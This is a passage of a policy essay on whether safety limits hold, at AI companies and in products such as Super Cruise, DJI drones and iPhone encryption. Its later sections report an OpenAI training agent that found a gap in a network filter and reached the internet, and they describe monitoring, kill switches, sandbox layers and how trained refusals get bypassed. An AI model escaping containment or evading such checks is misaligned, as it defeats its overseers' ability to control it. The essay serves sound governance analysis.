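The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power and Microsoft a strong reason to get rid of it. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had agreed to define AGI financially, as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit may be easier to verify than intelligence, but it has little to do with danger. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any claim to have reached AGI, and they extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through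 2032, even after AGI. In April 2026, they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, which removed most of what remained of the clause. The companies negotiated these changes without breaching the clause, since both were better off without it, and the public, which it was partly meant to protect, had no part in the negotiations.

**The attorneys general and OpenAI.** The nonprofit's control over OpenAI had already faced one severe test in November 2023, when its board fired Altman and said he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had the legal power to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without its employees and its main investor.

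In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general oversee charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the company needed the attorneys general of both states to let the plan proceed. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. This may be the clearest public case of an outside authority preventing an AI company from loosening a limit on itself, although the attorneys general were not the only source of pressure. Former employees and Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had also opposed the plan.

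The states allowed a revised restructuring that October, with conditions. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the states of major changes to its governance. But the restructuring removed the cap that OpenAI had placed on investors' profits.

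The attorneys general are better enforcers than DeepMind's founders were, because OpenAI can't hire them or buy them out. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the conditions took effect, so the directors mostly supervised themselves. There seems to be no public case of the safety committee stopping a release that managers wanted. California didn't base its lawsuit over the escaped agents on the conditions, so they remain untested in court.

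**Anthropic's trust.** Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gives the power to choose directors to a separate trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Their power grew in stages, and by April 2026, directors the trust had selected made up a majority of the board. The safety policy also gives the trust review and approval powers.

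As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe and presented the whole structure as an experiment. The provision has a reasonable purpose, since nobody else could correct trustees who behaved badly. But it also means that enough investors could remove the restraint, most likely when it had begun to cost them money.

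Since its flotation in November 2026, Anthropic has had public shareholders, who may care less about its mission than the early investors who accepted the trust when they bought in. How much this matters depends on how the votes are divided, because a failsafe that needs a very large majority is hard to use against founders and employees who hold many shares. The listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its purpose must normally own at least 2 percent of its shares, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. Only a few very large investors could have met the requirement before the flotation, but many funds now can, including some that would buy shares in order to sue.

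These suits can only challenge how directors balance the company's interests, so they can't force Anthropic to keep a particular safety promise. The trust could do more, because it can replace directors who ignore such a promise. It doesn't seem to have publicly opposed the company's managers on anything, including the decision to drop the pause promise, though the trustees may have agreed with that decision or influenced it in private. OpenAI's board also looked powerful until it used its power against the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees haven't yet tested whether staff and investors would accept such a decision from them.

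## Limits built into the product

Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from certain uses of Claude, but the company couldn't see whether the military complied. A maker can avoid that problem by designing a product that won't do the forbidden thing, so that nobody has to remember the rule or choose to follow it. But whoever controls the design can change it, so how long the limit lasts depends largely on who that is and how hard the design is to change.

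### The highway system Google dropped

In the fall of 2012, Google's self-driving team lent cars to employees who volunteered to test a highway driving system on their commutes. The volunteers drove to the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay full attention and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them.

Over the following weeks, people stopped paying attention anyway. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes one person who turned around at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. (The team later became Waymo.) Others napped or put on makeup, according to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*.

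The team considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but research on how slowly people take back control discouraged them. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to take over safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at highway speed. Google dropped the system and set out to build cars that need no driver. According to Business Insider, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that the better a driver-assistance system gets, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

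The volunteers' lapses are hard to explain as calculated choices. They had made a written promise to their employer, Google, and could expect to be caught if they looked away. People don't choose to get bored, so the threat of detection may do little to prevent boredom.

Waymo doesn't seem to have published how many people took part or how often they looked away, and it told the story while competing with carmakers that sold driver assistance. Still, its account agrees with the IIHS field studies, and the decision meant giving up a highway system that, Reuters reported, the company had seen as a quick way to get to market. Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020.

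Google solved the attention problem by planning to give the car more autonomy, which works only if the software can eventually drive without human help. Waymo could still reverse that decision and sell a supervised system, but it would have to develop and market a different product, not just update its software.

### Super Cruise and its map

General Motors (GM) still requires a driver to supervise Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, but also restricts where it works. Drivers can switch it on only on roads that GM has scanned with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car compares the resulting map with what its sensors detect to work out which lane it is in.

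GM launched Super Cruise in 2017 on divided highways and has since made the map nearly six times as large. The figures below come from GM TechLink, a company publication, and from reports by Motor1 and InsideEVs.

| Time | Miles of road | What GM added |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2019 expansion | About 130,000 | Divided highways |
| End of 2019 | Over 200,000 | Divided main roads with some intersections and traffic signals |
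| 2022 expansion | 400,000 | Undivided state and federal routes |
| Mid-2025 | Over 750,000 | Minor highways between small cities and towns |

GM has kept its basic rule that Super Cruise works only on mapped roads. Mapping another divided highway and adding it to the network follows this rule. But the original map also excluded intersections and oncoming traffic, and GM has gradually allowed both. On an undivided road, a driver may have to react to a car that drifts across the center line, and an accurate map doesn't make the driver watch for it.

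GM announced the expansion of hands-free driving to minor highways in February 2024, while its robotaxis were off the road after an incident in San Francisco (Axios, *GM adds hands-free driving on rural roads*, 2024). GM quoted a vice president as saying that lidar mapping "gives us an operating domain where we are confident" in the system. The company doesn't seem to have published what safety record it required before adding a new type of road.

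When GM announced the 2019 expansion, its customers had driven only 2.5 million miles with Super Cruise. A fleet with the average American death rate would have about a 97 percent chance of driving that far without a death. By April 2026, the total had reached a billion miles, according to GM (2026). An average fleet would have had more than ten deaths over that distance, so there should now be enough data for a useful comparison. But GM would need to publish crash rates for each type of road, because a good safety record on freeways is weak evidence of safety on undivided roads.

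GM also has a commercial reason to add roads to the Super Cruise map. Owners pay at least $39.99 a month for Super Cruise after the first three years, and the service is worth more to them if it works on more roads. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) announced a plan to let drivers take their eyes off the road from 2028, starting on highways.

Expanding the network of divided highways looks like an ordinary use of GM's rule. Based on the public record, adding new types of road looks more like erosion, although GM may have unpublished evidence that would make it recalibration. A careful company would proceed in small steps, each taken after the last one went well, but the shuttle engineers came to accept damaged seals in the same way.

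### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, began building no-fly zones into its products in 2013, although no American law required them. The drone's software compared its satellite position with a map and prevented it from taking off in or entering places such as the airspace around a major airport. Pilots with permission to fly there could ask DJI to unlock the zone.

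On January 13, 2025, DJI announced that it was replacing its drones' built-in no-fly zones with warnings in the United States. Its app now shows areas restricted by the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who gets an alert can dismiss it and keep flying, though doing so may break the law.

DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible for following the rules and don't ask manufacturers to enforce them. It had introduced the blocks when consumer drones were new and the rules were undeveloped. Since then, the FAA had begun requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location, which helps the authorities find people who break the rules. The blocks also delayed legitimate flights, including those of emergency services that had permission to fly but had to wait for DJI to unlock a zone.

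Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy team, called the decision "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". He warned that it could greatly affect pilots who know little about airspace restrictions, and said there was substantial evidence that the blocks had made flying safer. The timing also drew criticism. Four days before the announcement, a drone had hit and grounded a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The change can't have caused that collision because the old system was still running, and DJI said it had planned the update months earlier.

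DJI's argument about responsibility describes the law accurately but doesn't address safety. A block can prevent a violation, while an identity broadcast helps police find the pilot afterward. The difference matters most for careless or ignorant pilots, who may not realize they should take a warning seriously. Determined pilots had already found modified software that removed the blocks.

DJI had made a similar change in parts of Europe in 2024, so it could have published a comparison of flights near airports before and after, but it doesn't appear to have done so. The American change therefore looks like erosion, though DJI disclosed it and could reverse it with another update. DJI had introduced the blocks voluntarily and controlled the software, so they gave an employee who wanted to keep them no more power than a written promise would have.

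### What Apple can't undo

Until September 2014, Apple could extract some data from a locked iPhone, and it did so when police had a warrant. It then redesigned the phone's encryption to give up that power. Under the new design, the phone unlocks the data by combining the owner's passcode with a secret key inside its own hardware. Apple keeps no copy of either, so it can't hand over the contents of a locked phone even if it changes its mind. This is similar to Schelling's example of a truck whose driver doesn't control the lock.

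Apple could still weaken the design. In February 2016, a federal magistrate ordered it to help the FBI open the work iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing passcodes. Each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so without those limits a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in less than 15 minutes. The data was safe partly because of the encryption and partly because Apple refused to write the software. The government dropped the case after an outside firm got into the phone, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply.

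The British case involved data on Apple's servers. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' online backups, so it can open them for the police. In December 2022, it began to offer Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that leaves the keys only on the customer's devices. In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by the feature. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain instead of building a way in.

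Apple couldn't switch the feature off for people who were already using it, because it didn't have their keys. It said they would eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep using their online accounts. The encryption therefore still protected existing data after Apple decided to stop offering it, and the decision gave the government no back door. But the encryption didn't prevent Apple from withdrawing the strongest version of the limit from new British customers.

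### Limits on AI agents

A sandbox restricts which files, tools and websites an agent can reach. If someone hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, it still can't delete a folder outside the sandbox, as long as the barriers work. This protection doesn't depend on the agent behaving well or the user noticing the attack. But on a personal computer, the user can usually turn the sandbox off, and people who find it inconvenient have a reason to do so.

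In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, an automated check decides whether actions can proceed. Anthropic designed it to always block certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user approves them. A user who still wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organization's administrators can add more forbidden actions or turn auto mode off.

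This addresses approval fatigue better than a prompt does, because a tired user is less likely to switch modes without thinking than to click "approve". The rule still works only if the check recognizes the action, and the check missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Claude Code also goes back to manual approval, the weaker safeguard in that experiment, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

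A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, such a limit can work where the developer can't see what the customer is doing. The appeals court in the Pentagon case noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A customer who dislikes such a restriction can ask the developer for a different model or, like the Pentagon, find another supplier.

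Refusals trained into a model are less dependable than encryption, because users sometimes find wording that gets around them, and anyone who has the model's weights may be able to train them away. A developer can also change what a model refuses with each new version, and customers may discover the change only by trying an affected task.

### OpenAI's pause and its new containment rules

Unlike a car, which can't redraw its own map, a capable AI agent may find a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that isolation alone couldn't contain its strongest models, and it had another failure on September 20, 2026.

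An agent in training on a search task was supposed to reach only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the job didn't end for about another two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) said that the company's kill switch had failed.

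OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and running more tests in which it tried to break the containment. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also said it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI dates the whole pause from September 20 to October 1, by which time it had added network blocks in two independent layers.

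This followed the pattern of a good if-then commitment, since OpenAI stated its conditions before it resumed. But no outsider appears to have had the power to decide whether the company had met them. The pause also lasted only 11 days, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept one long enough for a rival to overtake it.

OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. Training for its most capable models now runs without live internet access. Three barriers enforce this, according to 日本時事新聞: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically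 stops the job.

OpenAI also built a central system, the Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in their program. If the Control Room breaks down, research jobs with the most capable models stop producing output. However, a faster halt helps only if someone gives the order promptly or the automatic stop works, and in September most of the delay came after a person had begun to look.

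OpenAI's ban on live internet access covers training, but after a safety review, employees can use an unreleased model in their ordinary work, where it may have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At that stage, it relies more on the model's own behavior and on monitoring, protections it doesn't yet trust during training.

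OpenAI could reverse all of these rules on its own. Under its 2025 framework, which it is now rewriting, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Although the new barriers took a lot of engineering to build, OpenAI could reopen a network connection with very little work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue such training, but it treats full safety cases as a goal and describes its guidelines as likely to change.

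The law might make a reversal harder. But if the offline rule isn't in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, California probably can't use SB 53 to punish OpenAI for dropping it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. If the law specifically required developers to contain models during training, OpenAI could not decide on its own to stop doing so.

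### Who can undo each limit

| Limit | Who can undo it | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's decision not to sell supervised driving | Waymo | A different product |
| Super Cruise's map | GM | A software update |
| DJI's no-fly zones | DJI, or owners with modified software | A software update |
| Encryption of data already on an iPhone | The owner, or someone who finds a way in | The passcode or a security flaw |
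| Apple's offer of encrypted backups | Apple | Withdrawing the feature |
| An agent's sandbox on a user's computer | The user or their organization | A change of settings |
| Actions that auto mode never approves | The user or their organization | Leaving auto mode |
| Refusals trained into a model | The developer, or anyone who has the weights | More training |
| OpenAI's offline training and central halt | OpenAI | A change to its own systems |

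Limits built into a product withstand pressure from users better than promises do. GM's customers presumably get as bored as Google's volunteers did, but none of them can use Super Cruise on an unmapped road. A built-in block also keeps working however often people encounter it, whereas they pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly. Removing the block requires an update, which owners may notice. Outsiders can't see OpenAI's training systems, so they wouldn't notice a limit being removed from them.

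When the maker wants to loosen a limit, most of these designs offer little more protection than a promise. Apple's encryption offers more because Apple gave up the keys, but an owner who forgets the passcode can lose the data, and the police may get nothing even with a valid warrant. AI developers would find this approach hard to copy, and sometimes they shouldn't. If OpenAI had made its containment impossible to change, it couldn't have closed the gap it found in September.
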